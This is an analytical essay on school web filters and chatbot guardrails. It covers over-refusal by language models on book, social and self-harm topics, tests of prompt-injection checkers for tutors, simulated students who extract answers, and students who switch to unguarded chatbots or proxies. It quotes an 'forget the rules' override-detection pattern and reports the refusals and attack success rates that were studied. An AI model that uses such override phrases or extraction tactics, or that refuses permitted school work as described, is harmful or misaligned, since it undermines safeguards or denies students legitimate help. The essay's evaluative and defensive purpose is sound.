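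The 1.9 billion figure can't be turned into an error rate. It includes advertisements and other parts of pages that students may never have noticed were missing, and nobody checked which blocks were mistakes. The reporters also chose many of the districts because they had made news by banning library books. The records are better evidence of what kinds of material filters still block. One Georgia district's filter stopped videos about Picasso and a physics lesson. Missouri's Rockwood district blocked its middle school students from visiting the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ+ young people.

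### How often chatbots refuse school subjects

Six language models almost never refused to discuss books that parents have tried to remove from schools, as they probably would have if they over-blocked the way web filters do. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) chose 200 books that people had formally challenged in American schools or libraries and 200 similar books with no recorded challenge. They gave each model 17 prompts about each book and got 30 refusals in 40,800 replies. The paper gives 0.07% as the refusal rate for challenged books, but that is the rate for all 400. The difference it reports between the two groups implies a rate of about 0.13% for the challenged books, which is still negligible.

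The models added warnings instead. Depending on the model, warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common in replies about challenged books. When the researchers asked for a book's most controversial or explicit scenes, the models gave cautious replies about nearly every book, including those that nobody had challenged. A student who phrases an innocent question badly may therefore get an unwarranted warning, though this would hinder the student much less than a blocked page.

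Other subjects get more refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. Repeating an encyclopaedia is an unusual task, so these aren't classroom rates. The researchers reran the test every two weeks and found changes that no company had announced. In September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, which could have disrupted a health lesson that had worked the month before.

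In the one case involving war, *EducationQ* (2025) found that two OpenAI models, both now old, repeatedly returned nothing when given an exam question about political divisions during the Vietnam War. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's content moderation was the cause.

These results don't show what would happen in a chemistry class, where an honest question can closely resemble a dangerous one. Claude Opus 4.7's extra refusals in biology suggest that refusals may disrupt science lessons more than literature lessons.

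Self-harm is the topic on which chatbot refusals most closely match the record of school filters. When Arif and colleagues asked 13 models children's questions without any sign that a child was asking, 25.1% of all replies were refusals that offered no guidance. For questions about self-harm and mental health, the share was 83.8%. Some of those refusals may have been right to withhold information, but a child in trouble also needs to be told where to get help. Refusing without guidance has much the same effect as blocking a suicide prevention site. A school product that tells the model the students' age should do better.

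### Stricter checkers and honest questions

These tests mostly used models without a school's extra guardrails. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested separate checkers for a programming tutor, using 369 invented attacks and 111 honest questions. At its default setting, a general-purpose system called NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack but also blocked 18 of the honest questions, or 16.2%. At a looser setting, it let through 9 attacks and blocked no honest questions. Stopping those 9 attacks therefore meant blocking 18 honest questions, in a set with more than three times as many attacks as questions. Attacks are much rarer in a real class, so the default setting would block far more honest questions for each extra attack it stopped.

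The default setting blocked 6 of the 21 honest questions written in the voice of a curious beginner, but only 1 of the 22 written in the voice of someone testing the system's security. The samples are small, but blocking beginners' honest questions is a concern because beginners are the students a tutor most needs to help.

Maiorano's own system blocked no honest questions but let through 46% of the attacks. None of those 171 attacks produced a solution, according to a simple automatic check that may have missed subtle leaks. The model provider's filter stopped 71 of them, and the tutor, following its ordinary instructions, refused or redirected the other 100. A vendor whose tutor has good instructions may therefore be able to use a lenient checker and leave doubtful cases to the tutor.

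Students sometimes use suspicious phrases innocently. One of Maiorano's rules matches "forget" followed later by "rules" or "instructions", because attackers tell chatbots to forget their rules. It would also match "I always forget the rules for dividing fractions". Another rule matches "give", "full" and "solution" in that order, so it would match a student's request to "give me feedback on my full solution". The 111 honest questions evidently contained no such phrases, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrongly blocked questions could be as high as 2.7%.

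### When most alarms are wrong

A detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms when the prompts it looks for are rare. Suppose students send 10,000 prompts, and 100 of them are disguised attempts to get forbidden material. A detector that catches 90% of the disguised prompts raises 90 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 prompts, it raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

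The table applies the same calculation to detectors that researchers have tested, again assuming that 100 of every 10,000 prompts are disguised. The medical detector is the one from Cincinnati that looked for students derailing a practice interview, and the retrained checker is the one that Piet and colleagues updated every week.

| Detector | Disguised prompts caught | Honest prompts flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
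|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Medical detector | 82% | 7.7% | 82 | 765 | 10% |
| NeMo Guardrails, default | 100% | 16.2% | 100 | 1,606 | 6% |
| Retrained checker | 99.7% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

In the Cincinnati researchers' test, 75% of the medical detector's alarms were correct, because more than a fifth of the messages were attempts to derail the interview. If only 1% of messages were such attempts, a tenth of its alarms would be correct. The retrained checker does far better because it almost never flags a legitimate prompt. But it was detecting general-purpose bypass prompts, which are easier to recognise than a request disguised as homework.

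The 1% rate is an assumption, and students may make far more attempts against a tutor that withholds answers. If attempts were as common as the boundary testing Li and colleagues found (13.4% of messages), the detector in the example would be right 74% of the time. But disguised requests for dangerous material probably make up well under 1% of messages.

An individual student would notice the false alarms too. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, and its errors are independent, a student who sends 20 honest messages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be tolerable if a flag only makes the tutor more careful, but it is much worse if a flag blocks the message or triggers an email to a parent.

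### Whether over-blocking causes workarounds

Critics of strict filters argue that they encourage students to bypass them. A student who can't open a page for homework has a good reason to look for a way round the filter, and may later use the same method to play games. If that is right, a looser filter would lead to fewer workarounds.

Over-blocking is clearly the cause in some cases. The Markup describes Brooke O'Dell, a student in the Rockwood district who often finds pages blocked while doing homework. She opens them on her phone with her own data connection and emails the files to herself. Maya Perez, a student in Fort Worth, Texas, looked up abortion access on her phone and typed her notes into her school computer. Neither student would have done this if the page had opened. However, they didn't have to defeat the filter, because they could switch devices.

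It's harder to know how many workarounds start this way. Blocked schoolwork and workarounds overlap in CDT's survey, but other things could produce both. A student who spends more time online will run into more blocks of every kind and have more chances to get round them. A strict district may also have started with more students who misused its network.

The district records give limited support to the argument defenders of filters can make that most workarounds are for games and social media. Those categories are among the most often blocked, but the records count blocked requests rather than successful workarounds, and a single page with several social media buttons may generate several blocks. The records also don't measure how badly a student wanted each page. A student may be more likely to look for a workaround when one source for an essay due the next day is blocked than when ten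 games are.

A district could test the claim by loosening its filter in some schools before others and comparing how much proxy use appears in its logs. The district in Katy, Texas, could have made a similar comparison when its school board unblocked a category of LGBTQ+ sites for high school students but not for younger ones. The logs would miss students who use their phones instead, so the district would also have to ask students what they do.

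Over-blocking probably causes a real minority of workarounds, mostly ones in which students switch devices. Fixing it is worthwhile because it would help students with their schoolwork, but it wouldn't reduce most of the demand for games. Giving students an easy way to appeal a block might help more than loosening the filter. Only 3 of the 16 districts let students ask directly for a site to be unblocked, so for most students it was quicker to use a phone.

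Mistaken refusals by chatbots may do more to teach students bypass than mistaken blocks by web filters do. A student whose honest question is refused will naturally reword it, and rewording is also how students get past guardrails on forbidden requests. But most of the requests that Securly's AI deflected were for finished schoolwork, which it was meant to refuse, so eliminating every mistaken refusal wouldn't give those students what they wanted.

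### Partial answers and explained refusals

A web filter can only show a page or block it, but a chatbot can answer part of a question. If a student asks about poison gas in the First World War for a history essay, it can explain what the gas did to soldiers and why countries later banned it, without explaining how to make it. An honest student then gets most of what the essay needs, even if the chatbot wrongly treated the essay as a cover for a harmful request.

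Refusing more often isn't necessarily safer. Among the ten models that Park and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-12B-it refused outright in 16.9% of cases, and attacks against it succeeded 18.3% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna offered safe alternatives more often, and attacks against it succeeded 11.4% of the time. Offering alternatives evidently didn't prevent the lower rate, but it may not explain it, since the two models differ in many other ways.

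Child-safety experts also prefer this approach. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), they consistently described refusal as harmful because it misses a chance to support a young person. The paper argues that tests shouldn't use refusal as their default measure of safety. MinorBench used it that way, and a vendor that tuned its product to such a test would probably block too much.

There is less evidence that explaining a refusal stops students from trying again. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) suggests that a child who gets a vague refusal may keep prompting, while a clear warning about danger may stop them. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a reason for its scoring system and didn't test it. Explanations can also help students get around the guardrail. Maiorano's tutor tells students when a request looks like a demand for a complete solution, which shows honest students how to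 ask for help but also lets dishonest ones know what to disguise next time.

Partial answers bring back some risk of under-blocking, because a refusal can still contain dangerous information and a hint can give away most of a solution. Vendors therefore need to check what information a reply contains as well as whether the chatbot refused.

Over-blocking should still do less harm with chatbots than it did with web filters, at least where the vendor lets a capable model handle doubtful questions. A product that relies on a strict separate checker, or on a rule against anything off-topic, will probably repeat many of the filters' mistakes. Neither kind of product can satisfy a student who wants a finished essay, however well it explains its refusal.

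## Switching to unguarded tools, and what monitoring can see

A student who wants a finished essay can easily get one from another chatbot on a phone or home laptop. When districts were first blocking ChatGPT, Joseph South of the International Society for Technology in Education told Education Week (2023) that a student needed very little tech savvy to open the site outside school and copy its work into the district's system for handing in assignments.

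### The price of an answer

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with maths tutors allow a rough estimate of how many messages it takes to get an answer out of a tutor. Their trained simulated student got the answer from Llama-8B in 34% of conversations, and the successful ones took nearly eleven messages. If failed conversations take about as long, getting one answer takes about three conversations, or more than 30 messages. When the same tutor reasoned before replying, it leaked the answer in only 3% of conversations, which raises the estimate to over 350 messages. An ordinary chatbot will usually answer after one message, though the student has to type in the problem. No real student would send 350 messages, so a good defence probably does more to send determined students elsewhere than to make them do the work.

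Asking the tutor outright also takes little effort, and it sometimes worked in the Washington pilot. The easiest plan for a student is therefore to ask once or twice and switch to an unguarded tool if that fails.

Switching has some drawbacks. The other chatbot doesn't have the assignment or the class materials, and a teacher may notice a phone. But most of the effort comes the first time, because the other chatbot is still open for the next problem. By contrast, a student who gets an answer from the classroom chatbot by arguing with it usually has to argue again for the next one.

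Even a product with a tutoring mode may not slow a student down much. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that a "Show me the answer" option let teenagers skip the tutoring. Parents can set hours during which new chats start in study mode, but a teenager could leave that mode by slightly editing the message.

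### A tutor meant to be the easiest path

Pisan, who built the programming tutor with eight levels of help, accepts that some students will leave it, since a determined student can always retype the problem elsewhere. Pisan therefore aims to make the guarded tutor "the path of least resistance" rather than impossible to bypass.

Because of this aim, the tutor rewrites an over-helpful reply in preference to blocking it, and a blunt demand for the solution is never enough by itself to make the tutor stricter. Pisan also counts interference with honest students as a failure. In the first full test, the checker sent back 43% of the tutor's replies to scripted students who honestly wanted help, partly because the tutor allowed confident students very little help, even when they couldn't find a bug. After Pisan raised the limit for students who showed their code and fixed several other faults,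 the figure fell to zero.

No one yet knows whether this keeps students from switching. Each test had only about two dozen messages, from scripted students who had no other tool to switch to. Pisan cites Kapoor and colleagues' experiment as evidence that students get round friction they find excessive, but those students pressed a permitted button and never had to leave the tutor. Pisan plans to measure how much friction real students put up with before they abandon the tutor.

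A guarded tutor can't be the easiest option for a student who wants only the finished program, because an unguarded chatbot will write it straight away. The tutor is more likely to be the easiest option for a student who is stuck on one step. Pisan's tutor can draw on the course's slides, lectures and textbook, which a general chatbot doesn't have unless the student supplies them. I expect students who want help to keep using tutors like this, but many who just want answers to switch to unguarded chatbots.

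### How the web filter keeps other chatbots out

On a school laptop, the web filter largely determines whether a student can reach another chatbot. Several large districts now rely on filters to block AI. In September 2026, New York City blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students up to 8th grade, and Los Angeles imposed a moratorium on AI on school devices for the school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets in Los Angeles. Students can still use a chatbot on a phone at home.

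Turning generative AI off across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible, according to Klein (2026) in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. One reason is that Google now puts AI-generated answers on the same page as its search results, so a filter that blocks chatbots by address lets these answers through. By November 2026, according to Rubin in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, Fairfax County in Virginia had built a browser plug-in that hides the answers. Niles Community Schools in Michigan had published a similar one, with a warning that Google often changes its search page and may break the plug-in. Securly has added the same kind of blocking to its filter.

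Google plans to turn off both its AI tools and Search by default for school accounts in early 2027. Administrators can turn them back on, but a school that blocks the AI will also lose Search. Schools had a similar problem in 2010, when some blocked Google's encrypted search page and lost their email too. This time Google has chosen to tie the two services together, and New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines.

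A proxy or VPN can undo much of this blocking. A proxy can fetch a chatbot's page just as it can fetch a games page, and that chatbot has none of the school's instructions or checkers. A student can therefore avoid the classroom chatbot's guardrails with a twenty-year-old method for getting past web filters, and doesn't need to write a clever prompt.

It's much harder to say how often students do this. *How to Get ChatGPT Unblocked at School* (Chanturidze, 2024), published that July on a VPN review site, recommended using a VPN. This shows that somebody thought the idea would attract readers, but not that students followed the advice. Nobody appears to have published a count from 2025 or 2026. Filter logs would be a poor source for one, because a filter that misses a proxy doesn't record what the student opened through the proxy.

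The practice is probably uncommon among students who have their own phones, since using a phone is easier. It may matter more to a student whose only computer belongs to the school. Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026), based on interviews and focus groups with 61 people aged 14 to 22, describes a student who couldn't afford the calculator required for maths and used a phone app instead. When the school banned phones, not every classroom had a calculator to lend. Students' access to chatbots presumably also depends on which devices they own.

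### Phone bans and a Sunday in November

Phone bans could make proxies more attractive by removing the easier option during the school day. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on students' phones, 22 of them dating from that year, according to *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026). By July 2026, 42 states had phone legislation, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count relayed by AirDroid, which sells parental control software. Phone bans leave school laptops in the classroom, and about 88% of public schools give every student a device, according to figures that Lightspeed Systems quotes.

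Many students still use their phones in class, though. *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) reports national surveys of teenagers from October 2025 and May 2026. The share who said they ever used their phones during core classes rose from 28% to 42%. In schools that banned phones for the whole day it rose from 25% to 35%, and in schools with looser rules from 32% to over 50%. Teachers and students in San Diego told Axios that phones were still common in classrooms a year into the ban (*Despite San Diego school phone ban, students still find a way*, 2026). So a ban makes switching harder in lessons but doesn't prevent it, and it has no effect on homework done at home.

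There is some evidence that off-task activity continues on school laptops after a phone ban. The principal of a middle school in McPherson, Kansas, banned phones after she took over in 2022. The Star's *Chromebook remorse* (2026) reports that bullying and disciplinary incidents quickly fell, but that students kept playing video games on their school Chromebooks and sent each other mean messages by email. This shows that a phone ban leaves a large source of distraction in place, but not that students played more on their Chromebooks because they had lost their phones.

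DNSFilter (2025), a company that sells web filtering, reported that traffic to sites for proxies and filter avoidance "spiked 83%" on 9 November 2025, compared with the average for the previous 12 months. It also said that phone bans were making students more likely to use school devices for things they would otherwise do on their phones. The figure is weak evidence for that explanation. It covers one day, and anyone who checks a full year of traffic will find some days far above average. The day was also a Sunday, when almost no school was enforcing a phone ban. If bans had caused the increase, it should have appeared on school days and lasted.

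The 83% also appears to cover all of DNSFilter's customers, including businesses. The company ranked education third among industries for these requests in October 2025, but one month's ranking can't show a change, and it may partly reflect how many schools are customers. A better test would measure proxy requests per student on school days before and after a ban, and compare the change with that in districts that had no new ban over the same period. States introduced their rules at different times, so filter companies probably already have the data.

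### What each route leaves behind

A school learns very different things depending on which route a student takes.

| What the student does | What the school's records are likely to contain |
|---|---|
| Opens an unrecognised proxy through a network filter | A visit to the proxy's address, perhaps labelled as educational |
| Gets past a school chatbot's guardrails | The whole conversation, including the forbidden reply |
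| Uses another chatbot on a school laptop with prompt logging | The prompts and replies, if the software supports that chatbot |
| Uses a phone with its own data connection | Nothing |

Lightspeed Systems warns schools that when a student gets past a web filter, "you stop knowing what's going on". Software on the laptop can let the school see some of this activity again if it recognises the proxy.

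A student who gets a disguised request past a school chatbot's guardrail, by contrast, leaves a transcript, because the request has to be typed into the vendor's own system. The transcript may still go unnoticed. An automatic checker that misses the request at the time may miss it again in the log, and a teacher with 100 students won't read everything they type. The transcript is most useful when a teacher already has a reason to look, such as an essay that doesn't sound like the student who submitted it. The vendor can also use it to repair the guardrail.

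Switching leaves only the finished work, unless the student carelessly pastes it into the classroom tutor, as some did in the Washington pilot.

A chatbot with loose guardrails may produce many worrying transcripts, while a strict one that students have abandoned produces very few. A school that judged the two by their logs could easily make the mistake of preferring the strict one.

### Software that logs prompts

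Prompt logging lets a school see what students ask chatbots that it hasn't bought. In May 2026 Lightspeed began offering AI Prompt Capture to some customers. A browser extension copies each prompt and reply from the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot into the school's activity report. The school chooses which groups of users to log. The same extension looks for proxies. Securly's figures on students' AI use show that it can also see what they ask.

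A student could quickly discover the limits of the logging. It works only where the school has installed the extension, and Lightspeed lists only three chatbots. A student can switch to another unless the web filter blocks it. Like a blocklist, the list will need updating as new chatbots appear, although a school can avoid some of that work by blocking every chatbot it can't log.

Districts already choose chatbots partly by whether they can monitor them. Denver Public Schools (2026) announced in January that it would block ChatGPT on school devices and its network. The notice cited OpenAI's plan to allow adult content and concerns about cyberbullying and "unmonitored interactions" in a group chat feature. A deputy superintendent said the district used Gemini because it was more compatible with the district's monitoring system and privacy rules, according to ParentsTogether's *Denver schools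 blocking students access to ChatGPT*. Boulder Valley, also in Colorado, gave a similar reason in March for blocking ChatGPT, Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026) reported.

The school may see everything students do with Gemini on its laptops but nothing they do with ChatGPT on their phones. Monitoring the laptops is still sensible for a district that is responsible for its own devices, but its records will then cover the better-behaved part of students' AI use.

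### Alerts that parents didn't get

Once a student has switched at home, monitoring falls to parents. ChatGPT for Teens can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's if a conversation suggests a serious risk, such as suicide or an eating disorder. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts before and after the August launch and published its results in October 2026. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

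Another set of tests produced two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. Two alerts is a very low number, but it isn't a success rate of 2 in 251, because a prompt can call for a helpline number without calling for a message to a parent, and one alert may cover a long conversation.

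OpenAI disputes the findings. It told ABC News that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company says that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. So the reported delay of several hours applies only once, when a parent sets up the link, but the testers' main complaint was that alerts never came.

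Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for more than three hours without getting an alert, but three hours could still fall within OpenAI's "several". The institute thinks that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Its results fit both explanations, because an account with weeks of history has presumably also had more time to finish linking. Testers could tell which explanation is right by linking new accounts, waiting two days, and then sending the same messages. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh.

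The institute registered some ChatGPT accounts as belonging to adults. Over many days of testing, ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. A teenager who gives a false date of birth may therefore get neither the teen guardrails nor the alerts. Some of the children in BMG Research's survey had given false dates of birth on other sites.

### Whether monitoring changes what students ask

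Schools hope that students will behave better if they know an adult may read their prompts, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. A convincing test would introduce prompt logging in some schools before others, tell the students about it, and compare the number of forbidden requests in the two groups. Even then, a drop might only mean that students had moved those requests to their phones.

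Phone bans are a loose comparison. In Silver and colleagues' survey, 44% of teenagers said their teachers had become less strict about phones over the year, while phone use in class rose. This suggests a rule deters students only while someone enforces it, though teachers may also have given up because students kept breaking it. Schools may also be unable to punish every student who breaks a rule. One 16-year-old told the Center for Digital Thriving that his school's in-school suspension was sometimes so full that staff couldn't send anyone else there.

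Monitoring software may deter students for longer than teachers can, because teachers tire, but it only deters students if they know about it. Lightspeed advises running a proxy detector silently at first, which is a good way to learn what students do but can't discourage them. An email to a parent, like those Khanmigo sends, is probably a much stronger deterrent than a log that nobody mentions.

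The same visibility could discourage honest questions. A student worried about pregnancy, or about a parent who drinks, may not ask a chatbot if the school can read the conversation. The direct evidence for this is also thin. Education Week (2023) described surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which growing numbers of parents and high school students were worried about schools' data collection and monitoring. But worried students may still ask their questions, and the surveys mostly concerned older kinds of software.

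I think monitoring is still likely to discourage some students from asking for help. Lightspeed itself argues that students seek help more readily through channels that feel private and comfortable, and a Chromebook that copies every prompt to the school is hardly private. Students who hold back at school can still ask a chatbot at home, and ChatGPT told Common Sense Media's testers that it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations.

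### The privacy objection and the schools' reply

The Center for Democracy & Technology objects that schools collect data and watch students without thinking enough about the consequences. Hackers can steal the records, and monitoring gives schools new ways to over-punish students who are already at risk. The Center for Digital Thriving cites research showing that school discipline falls disproportionately on Black and Latino students and LGBTQ+ students of colour. False alarms make this worse, since most alarms about rare behaviour are wrong.

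The objection is stronger for chatbots than it was for web filters. A filter's log might record that a student visited a health site, but a chatbot's log contains the question in the student's own words, often with the reason for asking.

Schools reply that they are responsible for what children do on school equipment. Denver makes this argument in its notice, and CIPA's monitoring duty gives it some support. Schools can also point out that when a child tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, an adult needs to know. Lightspeed adds that schools can choose to log only selected groups.

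The case for monitoring is convincing for emergencies and much less so for homework. An alert about a child in danger can save a life and requires the school to keep few records. Keeping every student's prompts to catch those who ask for answers exposes far more private material, and it misses students who use their phones instead. A school could send urgent alerts to a trained adult, delete ordinary prompts after a short time, and tell students plainly which prompts it will send and which it will delete.

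### The likeliest way out

The history of school filters suggests that students who want homework answers will most likely switch to an unguarded tool rather than try to get past a classroom chatbot's guardrails. Students who wanted a blocked page generally seem to have chosen easy methods over clever ones. Few British children had used a VPN to get around a school's blocks, and the American students The Markup interviewed used their own phones or laptops. This evidence isn't conclusive, because CDT's survey didn't separate bypassing from switching. But switching should be even easier for homework, which students mostly do outside lessons.

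During lessons the order may be different. If a school locks phones away and blocks other chatbots, the easiest route is to ask the school's own chatbot tutor for the answer. The next easiest, for students who already know a working proxy address, is to use the proxy to reach an unguarded chatbot. Writing a carefully disguised prompt takes more thought than either, so I expect it to be the rarest of the four routes, even though researchers have studied it most closely.
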